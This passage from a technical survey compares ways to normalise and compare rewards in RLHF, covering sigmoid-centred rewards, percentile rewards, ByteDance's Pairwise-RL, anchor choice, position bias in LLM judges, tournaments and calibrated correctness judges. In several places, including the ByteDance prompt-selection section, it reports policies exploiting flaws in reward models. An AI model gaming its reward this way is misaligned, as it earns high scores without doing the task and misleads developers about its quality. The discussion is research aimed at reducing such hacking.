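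Tests with other models suggest that the sigmoid mainly helps when the value function is unstable. With PPO, it prevented collapses in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and 8-billion-parameter Llama models but made little difference to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With GRPO, which has no value function, the effects were smaller. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen ended at about 84% with raw rewards and 81% with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues note that the method improves the best checkpoint only slightly. Its main benefit is that a developer can stop training at almost any time without getting a bad policy.

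During training, the reward models' predicted chance that a response would beat the reference matched the win rate, as judged by another language model, up to about 80%. Above that, the predictions were too high, which is a good reason not to keep training a policy toward higher scores. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

### Replacing scores with percentiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces a response's score with its percentile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If a new response scores higher than 18 of the starting model's 20 responses and lower than the other two, its reward is 0.9. Adding an offset to all of the prompt's scores, multiplying them by a positive factor or applying any other increasing function leaves the reward unchanged.

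The average of this reward over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by the reward model. Maximising the reward therefore maximises the win rate, subject to the KL penalty. In experiments by Balashankar and colleagues, this did about as well as existing methods on ordinary win rates, and better on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They report win rates up to 3–8% higher when the reward is further adjusted for policies that developers will use with best-of-n, or that attackers will sample repeatedly in search of a harmful answer.

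In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use percentiles for a different purpose, to make the normalizing constant Z easy to calculate. If we know Z, we can calculate the probability that the optimal policy gives any response, and train the model to match it one response at a time. With raw scores, Z is very hard to estimate because it depends mostly on rare responses with very high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

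With percentiles, no estimate of Z is necessary. If ties are rare, the percentiles q of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

The training loss for a single response is then

( q − β log Z − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) )²

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β log Z is 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely and those below it less likely. A response at the 95th percentile should become about six times as likely, and none should become more than about ten times as likely. On every prompt, the best policy beats the starting model 90% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.3 from it. Raw scores would move the policy much further from the starting model on prompts with wide gaps between the scores of responses.

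Because this loss trains on single responses rather than pairs, it can make both responses in a pair more likely when both are better than what the policy usually writes. A method that uses only the gap between them may make one less likely. Matrenok and colleagues tested the percentile method on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. Programs written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 20.9% of test cases before training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after training with the percentile method. They compared it only with other methods that can learn from a fixed set of responses, not with PPO or GRPO.

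Percentiles have the same drawback as dividing by the standard deviation. If the starting model's answers to an arithmetic question are all correct and differ only in punctuation, their rewards still run from 0 to 1. The policy then moves as far from the starting model as it would on a prompt where some answers are dangerous and others are excellent. Percentiles also give the maximum reward to any response that beats all the starting model's answers, whether it is slightly better or far better. They suit a developer who cares how often the new model beats the starting model but not by how much.

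### Choosing training prompts by score

Choosing which prompts to train on requires comparisons across prompts, so offsets matter again. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance made this choice. The company added five million prompts to its original one million, but the trained policy did not improve. Its reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but many high-scoring responses were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

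ByteDance therefore kept only the new prompts with the lowest 10% of scores, which were harder for the policy and less open to exploitation. Score distributions varied by kind of task, so it normalised the scores within each domain before choosing. Suppose mathematics prompts average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and creative writing prompts average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A mathematics prompt at 0.5 has a lower raw score than a writing prompt at 0.7, but the writing prompt has the lower normalised score because it is two standard deviations below its domain's average and the mathematics prompt is only one below.

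Normalising scores within each domain keeps the differences between prompts in that domain, which centring each prompt separately would remove. It also removes any real difference in difficulty between domains, so a similar share of prompts is selected from each, even if the policy needs more training in one. Combined with training on coding and mathematics first, this selection raised the score on one of ByteDance's internal test sets by 1.1 points, but that result does not show how much the normalisation contributed.

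## Comparing responses directly instead of scoring each one

Several corrections used in policy training turn scores back into comparisons by subtracting a reference score or a group average. A pairwise reward model can compare two responses directly, without scoring either one. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way at ByteDance and called the method Pairwise-RL.

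### The argument against scores

Xu and colleagues argue that prompts and responses vary too much for a scalar reward model to stay calibrated across all of them. A miscalibrated model gives PPO rewards of the wrong size, which makes training unstable. Choosing the better of two responses is easier. They also expect it to work better on unfamiliar data, because a model that only compares responses doesn't have to get an absolute reward level right.

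Xu and colleagues also object to how developers turn language models into reward models by training them to output a number instead of text. They prefer to ask the model a question and read the answer from its ordinary vocabulary, so that it can use what it learned in pretraining.

However, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the best policy, so policy training depends less on a scalar model's reward levels than the argument for direct comparison implies. Differences in reward scale between prompts do matter, but win probabilities have the same problem. If raters agree more about arithmetic than about essays, a pairwise model trained on their choices will also give more extreme probabilities for arithmetic.

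### How Pairwise-RL works

The reward model receives a prompt, two responses and the question of whether one is better than the other. Developers can add a rule for prompts that need one. The model learns to answer "yes" or "no" with the same kind of loss used to train language models to predict the next word.

Pretrained models often favour a response because of its position, for example by preferring whichever comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore put each training pair in the batch twice, once in each order. They also penalise inconsistent answers. If y is a new response and y\* is the one it faces, the penalty is

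( P(yes | is y better than y\*?) − P(no | is y\* better than y?) )²

multiplied by 0.1. They kept this weight small so that the model could still give somewhat different answers in the two orders.

During policy training, y\* is the anchor response, which stays the same for a given prompt. The reward is the average of the two answers:

reward(y) = ½ [ P(yes | is y better than y\*?) + P(no | is y\* better than y?) ]

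If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 in the first order and "no" a probability of 0.56 in the second, the reward is their average, 0.63. If the two responses are identical, both questions contain the same text, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the reward is exactly 0.5, however biased the model is towards one position or towards the word "yes".

PPO then maximises this win probability minus a KL penalty, whose coefficient of 0.001 is so small that it hardly limits the policy. If one response wins one percentage point more often than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's should grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, according to the formula for the best policy. In practice, how far the policy moves depends mainly on how long training lasts. Xu and colleagues expect the win probability to discourage reward hacking because, like sigmoid-centred rewards, it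 levels off once a response is far better than the anchor.

The anchor complicates PPO's value function, which has to predict a reward that depends on text outside the policy's input. Xu and colleagues tried two solutions on a smaller model. The first added the anchor to the value function's input. The second gave only the prompt and the new response to the value function, which learned from a scalar reward model trained to imitate the pairwise one. The first solution scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher in five of six test categories and 0.4 points lower in the sixth, instruction following.

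Xu and colleagues blame the imitation step, because a scalar model has to score each response without seeing the other. Their formula for that step may also be at fault. It fits the difference between two scalar scores directly to the win probability, but two identical responses have a score difference of 0 and a win probability of 0.5, so no scalar model can match the target for them. Applying σ to the difference first would remove this conflict, because σ(0) = 0.5.

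### Accuracy and policy results

Xu and colleagues trained the pairwise model on 261,760 human comparisons and tested it against a scalar model:

| Test data | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, both orders | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Different from the training data | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

On RewardBench, the pairwise model scored 91.0%, about the same as the scalar model. Its advantage on the other two sets is slightly larger than the two points Munos and colleagues found between their pairwise and Bradley-Terry models. On unfamiliar data, though, the pairwise model did better than the scalar one only when the responses were in the more favourable order.

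These tests show that reading two responses together, or answering in words, can increase the number of correct choices within a prompt. They count only those correct choices, so they don't provide evidence for or against the argument about calibration.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with each method. Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests and ordinary PPO scored 50.9. The results on public benchmarks were less uniform:

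| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning with unfamiliar rules | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 90.5 | 90.0 |
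| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 47.4 | 45.9 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, which let them train the policy for longer. That is plausible, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm it.

### What the comparison leaves open

Pairwise-RL changed the reward model and the objective at the same time. The baseline maximised scalar scores, while the new method maximised the probability of beating an anchor. Yet a scalar model can supply that probability too, and Xu and colleagues give the formula themselves:

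P(y beats y\*) = σ( r(y) − r(y\*) )

Any prompt offset cancels here, just as it does in a pairwise model. Separating the two changes would take a run with the combination that the main experiment left out:

| Objective | Scalar reward model | Pairwise reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | Baseline | Not possible |
| Maximise the chance of beating an anchor | Not tested | Pairwise-RL |

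The untested combination is close to the sigmoid-centred reward of Fu and colleagues, which improved on raw scores without a pairwise model. Some or all of the 1.4-point gain may therefore come from the new objective. A developer who already has a scalar model can try that objective first, because it needs only one extra score per prompt, for the anchor.

Using a fixed anchor also removes one theoretical advantage of pairwise models, their ability to represent a cycle of preferences. Each response gets a single number, its chance of beating the anchor, and ranking responses by a single number can't produce a cycle.

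### Choosing the anchor

Xu and colleagues call the anchor the "ground truth", but the model wrote it. They sampled n responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model that policy training starts from, and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. The best of one is simply a single sample. They varied n on a smaller policy and also tried the worst of five:

| Anchor | Overall score of the trained policy |
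|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 1 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped up to n = 30. Even the worst of five samples was a more useful anchor than a single sample, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its greater stability. A single sample may be unusually good on one prompt and unusually bad on the next, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts.

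A simple calculation supports this explanation. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best or worst of five responses varies about two-thirds as much as a single response, and the best of 30 about half as much. The best and worst of five are equally stable, so the 0.6-point difference between them measures the effect of quality. The worst of five is lower in quality than a single sample but more stable, and it gained 0.9 points. Stability seems to matter at least as much as quality, although these differences are small and the results have no error margins. Coding did not follow the pattern, scoring highest with a single sample (18.6, compared with 17.3 for the best of 30).

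Xu and colleagues suggest that the decline after n = 30 occurs because the scalar model's very highest scores are less trustworthy. Chance could also explain a drop of half a point. Under the same normal distribution, the best of 50 responses scores on average only 0.2 standard deviations higher than the best of 30, so the anchors can't differ much.

The experiment shows that Pairwise-RL still needs a stable reference level across prompts, which now has to come from the anchor. If two responses to different prompts are equally good, but one is compared with an anchor that is 1.0 worse in log odds and the other with an anchor that is 1.0 better, their rewards are 0.73 and 0.27. Sampling more candidates makes the anchor's quality depend less on luck, but it doesn't make anchors equally good on prompts the model handles well and prompts it handles badly, where 30 sampled proofs can all be wrong.

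In policy training, subtracting the average reward for the prompt removes most of this difference, but the anchor still affects the scale of the rewards. If two responses differ in quality by 1.0 and the anchor is midway between them, their probabilities of beating it differ by 0.24. If the anchor is 3.5 better than that midpoint, the probabilities differ by only 0.03. An anchor far beyond the policy's ability therefore gives the policy very little to learn from.

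A developer who filters a data set cannot make such a correction. A win-probability cutoff of 0.6 sets the same standard for every prompt only if the prompts' anchors are equally good, and people would probably have to check or write the anchors to ensure that.

### The cost of comparing

The cost of judging a group of responses depends on which ones the reward model compares. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives the count for all pairs in a group of G responses as G(G − 1)/2, doubled if the judge sees both orders. For eight responses, the options are:

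| Method | Judgements | Responses read |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score for each response | 8 | 8 |
| Pairwise against an anchor, one order | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise against an anchor, both orders | 16 | 32 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 56 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 112 |

The last column matters because a pairwise model reads two responses per judgement. Comparing all pairs in both orders requires processing 14 times as much response text as scoring each response once. The difference also grows with group size. For 16 responses, the anchored method needs 32 judgements and the full comparison needs 240.

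*MatrixReward* keeps the number of requests down in another way. Its judge compares two responses on several criteria written for the prompt and returns a winner or a tie for each criterion in a single request, so adding criteria does not add requests.

A developer can also show the judge the whole group at once. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a model to interpret people's emotions in videos. The judge compares four candidate responses and then grades each from 1 to 10 in a single call. The trained model was more accurate than earlier open models, but the method also introduced new reward criteria, so the result does not show how much the joint grading helped.

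### Reusing old responses as anchors

*RankBuffer* (2026) spreads the computation over training by keeping a list of anchor responses for each prompt, ordered from worst to best and starting with four. An LLM judge reads the list with one new response and decides where the response belongs, so a group of eight responses takes eight calls, which can run in parallel. If several responses fall between the same two anchors, one more call ranks them against each other. New responses join the list when they extend it or split a crowded interval, and old anchors drop out once no responses land near them.

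In a training run with 1,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and four passes, this took 36,900 judge calls, or about nine per group. Comparing all pairs in both orders would have taken 224,000. Counting calls makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the judge rereads every anchor in each call. Even with four anchors, the judge reads 40 responses over eight calls, compared with 32 when using a single anchor in both orders.

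Updating the anchors as the policy changed had mixed results in the experiments. It raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 when the first anchors came from an existing data set, but lowered it from 56.5 to 55.3 when they came from the policy's own early responses. Anchors may not need updating if the policy itself could have written them, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' choice to sample theirs from the starting model.

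### Position bias

Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, so developers look for ways to reduce position bias with fewer. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), which trains a model to explain its answers to questions about chest X-rays, randomizes which of two explanations the judge sees first. Over many comparisons, neither explanation gains from its position, but position can still make any single comparison wrong.

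Suppose a judge adds 1.0 in log odds to whichever response comes first. One new response is exactly as good as the anchor and another is better by 1.0:

| New response | Shown first | Shown second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the anchor | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Better than the anchor by 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

With random positions, the judge has a one-in-four chance of seeing the equal response first and the better one second. The equal response then gets the higher reward, 0.73 against 0.50. Averaging the probabilities from both orders prevents this, but gives the better response 0.69 instead of the unbiased 0.73. Averaging the log odds instead would correct that as well.

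A third option, when responses are compared with an anchor, is to show the new response in the same position every time. The position bias then has the same effect as a better or worse anchor, and it never changes the ranking of the new responses. This needs only eight judgements for eight responses. It fails if the bias varies between responses, for instance if the judge favours the first position mainly when responses are long. It also can't be used when the policy's responses are compared with each other, because one of them has to come first.

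None of these methods can fix a judge as biased as the two in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering experiment that usually changed their answer when the order of the responses was swapped. Averaging such a judge's two verdicts would usually give a result near 0.5, which avoids false confidence but provides almost no information about which response is better.

### When LLM judges compare better than they score

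*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested whether LLM judges are more reliable when comparing or when scoring. Two judges read descriptions of how a simulated spacecraft landed. Both were more accurate when they compared or ranked the descriptions than when they scored each one separately, and the advantage was larger for the stronger judge.

The main reason was ties. The stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so about half of the pairs drawn from its scores were tied. A tie counts as half right, so a judge with that many ties can't exceed 75% accuracy even if it gets every other pair right. The stronger judge's rankings tied in only 2.7% of pairs.

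*RankBuffer* found a corresponding benefit in training. Its policy averaged 57.3 over four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best of five policies trained on separate scores from the same judge. That judge also graded the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to its preferences.

This evidence does not apply in the same way to Bradley-Terry models, whose scores can take any value and rarely tie. *RankBuffer* shows that rankings beat an LLM judge's coarse grades, but this does not establish that they beat a trained scalar model. Rankings also discard how much better one response is than another. *RankBuffer* shares this drawback with percentiles because it spaces its rewards evenly from −1 to 1 however similar the responses are.

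*CE-RM* (2026), by contrast, argues that the field's reliance on pairwise evaluation, together with poorly optimised criteria, helps explain why LLM judges that do well on benchmarks are often disappointing in reinforcement learning. Its judge grades one response at a time.

### Tournaments

An elimination tournament among eight responses takes only seven comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. But the tournament's three rounds must run in sequence, so it may be slower than a larger number of comparisons run in parallel.

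A tournament is also better at finding a winner than at ranking the rest. Even with a perfect judge and a random draw, the second-best response has a 3/7 chance of being in the same half of the bracket as the best one, in which case it is eliminated before the final. Four of the eight responses lose in the first round, and the results don't rank them against each other. An imperfect judge adds further errors. If the best response has a 75% chance of winning each match, it wins all three only 42% of the time.

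These losses may be acceptable for best-of-n, but policy training uses the reward of every response in the group. One remedy is to repeat the tournament with different draws and add up the results. Three tournaments take 21 comparisons, which is still fewer than comparing every pair in one order would take. ArenaRL, a baseline in *RankBuffer*, instead ranks the responses against a reference first and uses that ranking to seed the draw. *RankBuffer* reports nearly the same performance as the strongest method of this general kind, with less than half as much text for the judge to process.

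### Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Some large commercial models are also trained with comparison-based rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes their use in two open-weight models from Moonshot AI. One of them, Kimi K2, judges its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some guard against reward hacking, and some were written by human annotators for particular kinds of instruction.

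K2's training then subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt, so reward levels don't need to be comparable across prompts. Moonshot also continues to train the judge on tasks with checkable answers as the policy improves, to keep its more subjective judgments tied to evidence.

When a policy acts as its own judge, its judgement may drift. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* checked for this by comparing its policy's verdicts with those of a later Kimi model on 200 pairs every ten training steps. Agreement, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two verdicts are equally common, so the policy's judgement was useful but often differed from the Kimi model's. The policy kept improving despite these differences.

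According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge for Kimi K3 is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model outperformed every other model in its tests except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tournament reward can be part of a very strong training recipe. But K3 also had a new architecture, more efficient training and better data, so we can't tell from this result how much the tournament contributed.

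DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, replaced scalar reward models in DeepSeek-V4 with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither company reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. A tournament among responses to one prompt can work without calibration if the judge usually picks the better response. A developer who wants to use the same verdicts to filter data, or to combine them with rewards from an answer checker, also needs to know how often the verdicts are right and whether that rate holds across different kinds of prompts.

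## Judges that report calibrated absolute scores

A developer can also give each response a single score with a stated meaning, such as a grade from 1 to 9 or the probability that an answer is correct. If the score means the same thing on every prompt, it has no arbitrary offset, and one cutoff sets the same standard for a whole data set. Stating a meaning doesn't guarantee that the scores have it, so the developer needs labels on single responses to fit and check them.

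### A distribution over nine grades

The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is a language model that reads a prompt and response and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. These are its next-token probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to 1. The score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities. Using the most likely digit instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

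Training can use ordinary choices between two responses. The predicted preference is the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn independently for the rejected response:

P(chosen preferred) = Σ p(chosen gets grade i) × P(rejected gets a grade below i)

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this formula. Suppose each response's quality varies around its score r according to a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with the same spread for every response. The difference between two draws then follows a logistic distribution centred on r₁ − r₂, so the first draw is higher with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). The new model also lets the shape of the distribution vary, so the distribution for a response that divides raters can have peaks at 2 and 8.

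When grade distributions differ in shape, pairwise preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose response A gets grades 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B gets 1, 6 and 8, and C gets 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But all three average 5, so the cycle disappears when the developer scores each response by its average grade.

Training a judge only on which response was chosen still doesn't determine the offset of its grades over most of the scale. If the chosen response gets a 7 or an 8 with equal probability and the rejected one a 6 or a 7, the predicted preference is 75%. Lowering all these grades by 4 gives the same prediction. If the absolute grades are sensible, that must come from what the language model already associates with the digits, or from patterns shared across prompts.

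*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* sets the absolute level of scores by adding labels that call each response good (grades 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). If both responses are good, the loss counts only pairs of grades from 7 to 9 in which the chosen response's grade is higher, so moving both responses to the bottom of the scale increases the loss. When the two labels differ, the loss counts some additional pairs of grades to keep raising the chosen response's grade and lowering the rejected one's. This helps with ranking but can exaggerate how good or bad a response is.

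The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four reward model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. In a fairer test that changed only the loss, the same language model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower with the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the quality labels lowered the average to 73.9%, but these benchmarks compare responses only within prompts, so they don't measure whether the absolute scores improved.

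Expected calibration error (ECE) on the three quality levels gives more direct evidence about absolute scores. On RewardBench responses, it was 0.267 for the original language model, 0.106 after training on choices and 0.052 after training with quality labels. The last model had the advantage of training on the same three categories used in the test. Even without those labels, the model generally scored 100 clearly good responses above 5 and 100 clearly bad ones below 5. This agrees with the Poolwise finding that score levels can carry information even when the loss does not fix them.

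### Asking whether an answer is correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor give the score a more exact meaning, the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Their method has four steps:

1. A judge with about 26 billion parameters reads the problem, the response and a typed question, meaning a question with a fixed list of possible answers. Here the question is whether the final answer is correct, and the options are "correct" and "incorrect". An added output layer gives a probability for each option without writing any text.
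2. The judge answers twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the two probabilities of "correct" are averaged to reduce position bias.
3. A curve with two parameters converts this average p into the reward, r = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).
4. The policy trains on r with GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward but not dividing by its standard deviation.

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled responses from four other language models, then kept them fixed. The values were 1.04 and −0.56, so the curve mainly lowers the estimates, turning 0.90 into 0.85 and 0.50 into 0.36. Like any rising curve, it leaves the order of responses unchanged, so whether the probabilities are comparable across prompts depends on the judge.

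Leaving out the division in step 4 preserves the judge's uncertainty. Two responses with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 get advantages of ±0.02, while two with 0.95 and 0.05 get ±0.45.

### Results of training on the probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. The softmax judge in the table has the same underlying language model, averaging and calibration procedure as the new judge, but reads the ordinary next-token probabilities of the option letters. The random reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The researchers graded answers to MATH500, a test of 500 problems, against the known answers.

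| Reward used in training | MATH500 accuracy | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The random-reward run rules out the possibility that any training on these problems would have produced the gain. Responses became longer with both the calibrated judge and the answer key, so the extra length is not evidence of reward hacking. The difference between the calibrated judge and the answer key was −0.1 points (95% interval −1.75 to 1.5).

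The judge also stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed. Over the 25,600 responses in each training run, its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the softmax judge, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. One reason for the lack of a clear gain is that subtracting the group mean removes any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Another is that in 57% of groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so a better ranking could not help. When exactly one answer was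 correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the softmax judge.

The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a policy as capable as its judge.

### Where the calibration fails

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight. An answer key gives no signal when all eight attempts fail, so they added partial credit. The judge estimated which step contained the first error, and the reward became

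r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

where progress is the expected share of steps before that error. After 50 training steps, this reward had raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, while the answer key had raised it to 75.3%. Adding the partial credit to the answer key gave 75.7%. The differences between these three results are within the range of chance.

On these problems, the judge's average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. A change in the share of correct answers can cause this error even if the judge is just as good at recognising mistakes. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.56. On the hard problems the odds were 0.20, or 0.36 times as high. If the scores of correct answers and of incorrect answers were each distributed as before, an answer with a score of 0.50 would be correct only 27% of the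 time. The same reasoning is consistent with the judge's underestimates in the first experiment, where the policy solved most of the problems at least half the time.

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the weaker training result on this overconfidence, which made the rewards less distinct, with averages of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. But the partial credit also narrows the gap by design. A wrong answer with half its steps before the first error gets 0.25 even if the judge assigns zero probability to it being correct.

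Calibration also varied between subjects. The table shows results from applying the curve fitted on mathematics to other tests, without new labels. The third column is based on the judge's uncorrected probabilities.

| Test | All answers correct | Correct when the judge's probability exceeds 0.9 | ECE with the mathematics curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 36% | 87% | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48% | 94% | 0.074 |
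| IFEval (precise instructions) | 50% | 91% | 0.075 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% | 76% | 0.088 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 60% | 74% | 0.142 |

If a developer kept every answer scored above 0.9, 6% of the kept answers would be wrong on MMLU-Pro and 26% on programming. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge reading code without running it cannot see every case in which the code fails. Refitting the curve on 100 programming answers lowered the ECE on programming to 0.090.

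### Correctness and preference

A mathematics answer is either correct or not, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80% of answers with that score are correct. A birthday message has no correct answer, so its score could mean the share of raters who would call it acceptable, which depends on how demanding the raters are, or the share who would prefer it to a particular reference message, which depends on how good the reference is.

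Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparisons show that judging correctness and predicting preferences are different skills. They compared their judge with Skywork-V2, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, after fitting both to 100 labels. On single answers to different questions, the judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Skywork-V2. Skywork-V2 did better on the preference pairs of RM-Bench, with a Brier score of 0.079 against the judge's 0.160, and also on RewardBench 2.

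They also report that σ(r) averaged 0.90 on Skywork-V2's raw scores, though only 47% of the answers were correct. The Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities only for differences between scores, so this result does not count against it.

A judge calibrated to people's approval would still have the Pell Grant problem of unequal stakes, and monitoring it during training would take more work. Agnihotri and Kapoor could check all 25,600 responses in a run automatically. For open-ended writing, checking 300 responses at each of five points in training, with three raters per response, would take 4,500 human judgements.

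### A judge that both scores and ranks

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a judge for open-ended tasks that combines absolute scores with a comparison. It reads two responses, writes out its reasoning, scores the helpfulness of each and then ranks one above the other, with no ties allowed. They trained it by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

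| Part of the verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranks the correct response higher | +4 |
| Scores or strength of ranking differ from the labels | A penalty that grows with the error |
| Scores contradict the ranking | −0.5 |
| No readable verdict | −8 |

For example, a judge that ranks the pair correctly but is one point off on both one helpfulness score and the strength of the ranking gets 4 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 3.1. The penalty matters because every sampled verdict favoured the same response in 78% of groups, and a reward for the ranking alone would have given the judge no training signal from those groups.

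Raj and colleagues use "calibration" to mean closeness to the labelled grades, not agreement between probabilities and frequencies. Most of the training pairs were in Indian languages, and another model, Gemini Flash, labelled them. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters, but Raj and colleagues have not validated it against people's preferences in Indian languages.

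The scores may also not be fully absolute, because the judge always sees two responses. A good response might score lower when paired with an excellent one. A developer could test this by pairing the same response with several others and checking whether its score changes.

Raj and colleagues then trained a policy with the judge. Accuracy rose by 13.2 points on a programming test and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro. But scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short phrase from a text, largely because the policy had started putting the phrase in a full sentence. The policy also often copied the source text instead of translating it into English. Even when a judge grades helpfulness accurately, the policy can lose habits that the judge isn't asked about.

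Combining the judge with an answer checker caused a different problem. Raj and colleagues planned to use the judge for 70% of prompts and a checker that gives 1 or 0 for the rest. Training discarded any group in which all rewards were equal, which removed 35–49% of the checker's groups and none of the judge's. The judge therefore scored about 80% of the remaining groups, which gave it more influence than intended even though both rewards were on the same scale.

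### Rubrics and DeepSeek's judges

A rubric gives meaning to an absolute score by listing what a good response must contain. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write long answers, an LLM judge marks each item of a rubric 0, 0.5 or 1. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete items make scores more consistent and comparable between runs of the judge.

That kind of consistency does not make scores comparable across prompts. Suppose one prompt's rubric has four easy items, and a mediocre response satisfies them all for a score of 1. Another prompt's rubric has four demanding items, and an excellent response satisfies two fully and one partly for a score of 0.63. Rubric difficulty then acts much like a prompt offset. To use one cutoff for both prompts, a developer would need to have people grade responses on a common scale, then check that responses with equal rubric scores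 get similar grades.

A judge's written reasons are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations of pairwise judges with those that people gave for the same choices, and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed explanations. The judge only has to choose between two responses, so it can often be right for the wrong reason. The test measured how well the judges' explanations matched the human ones, so some of those counted as flawed may have been valid.

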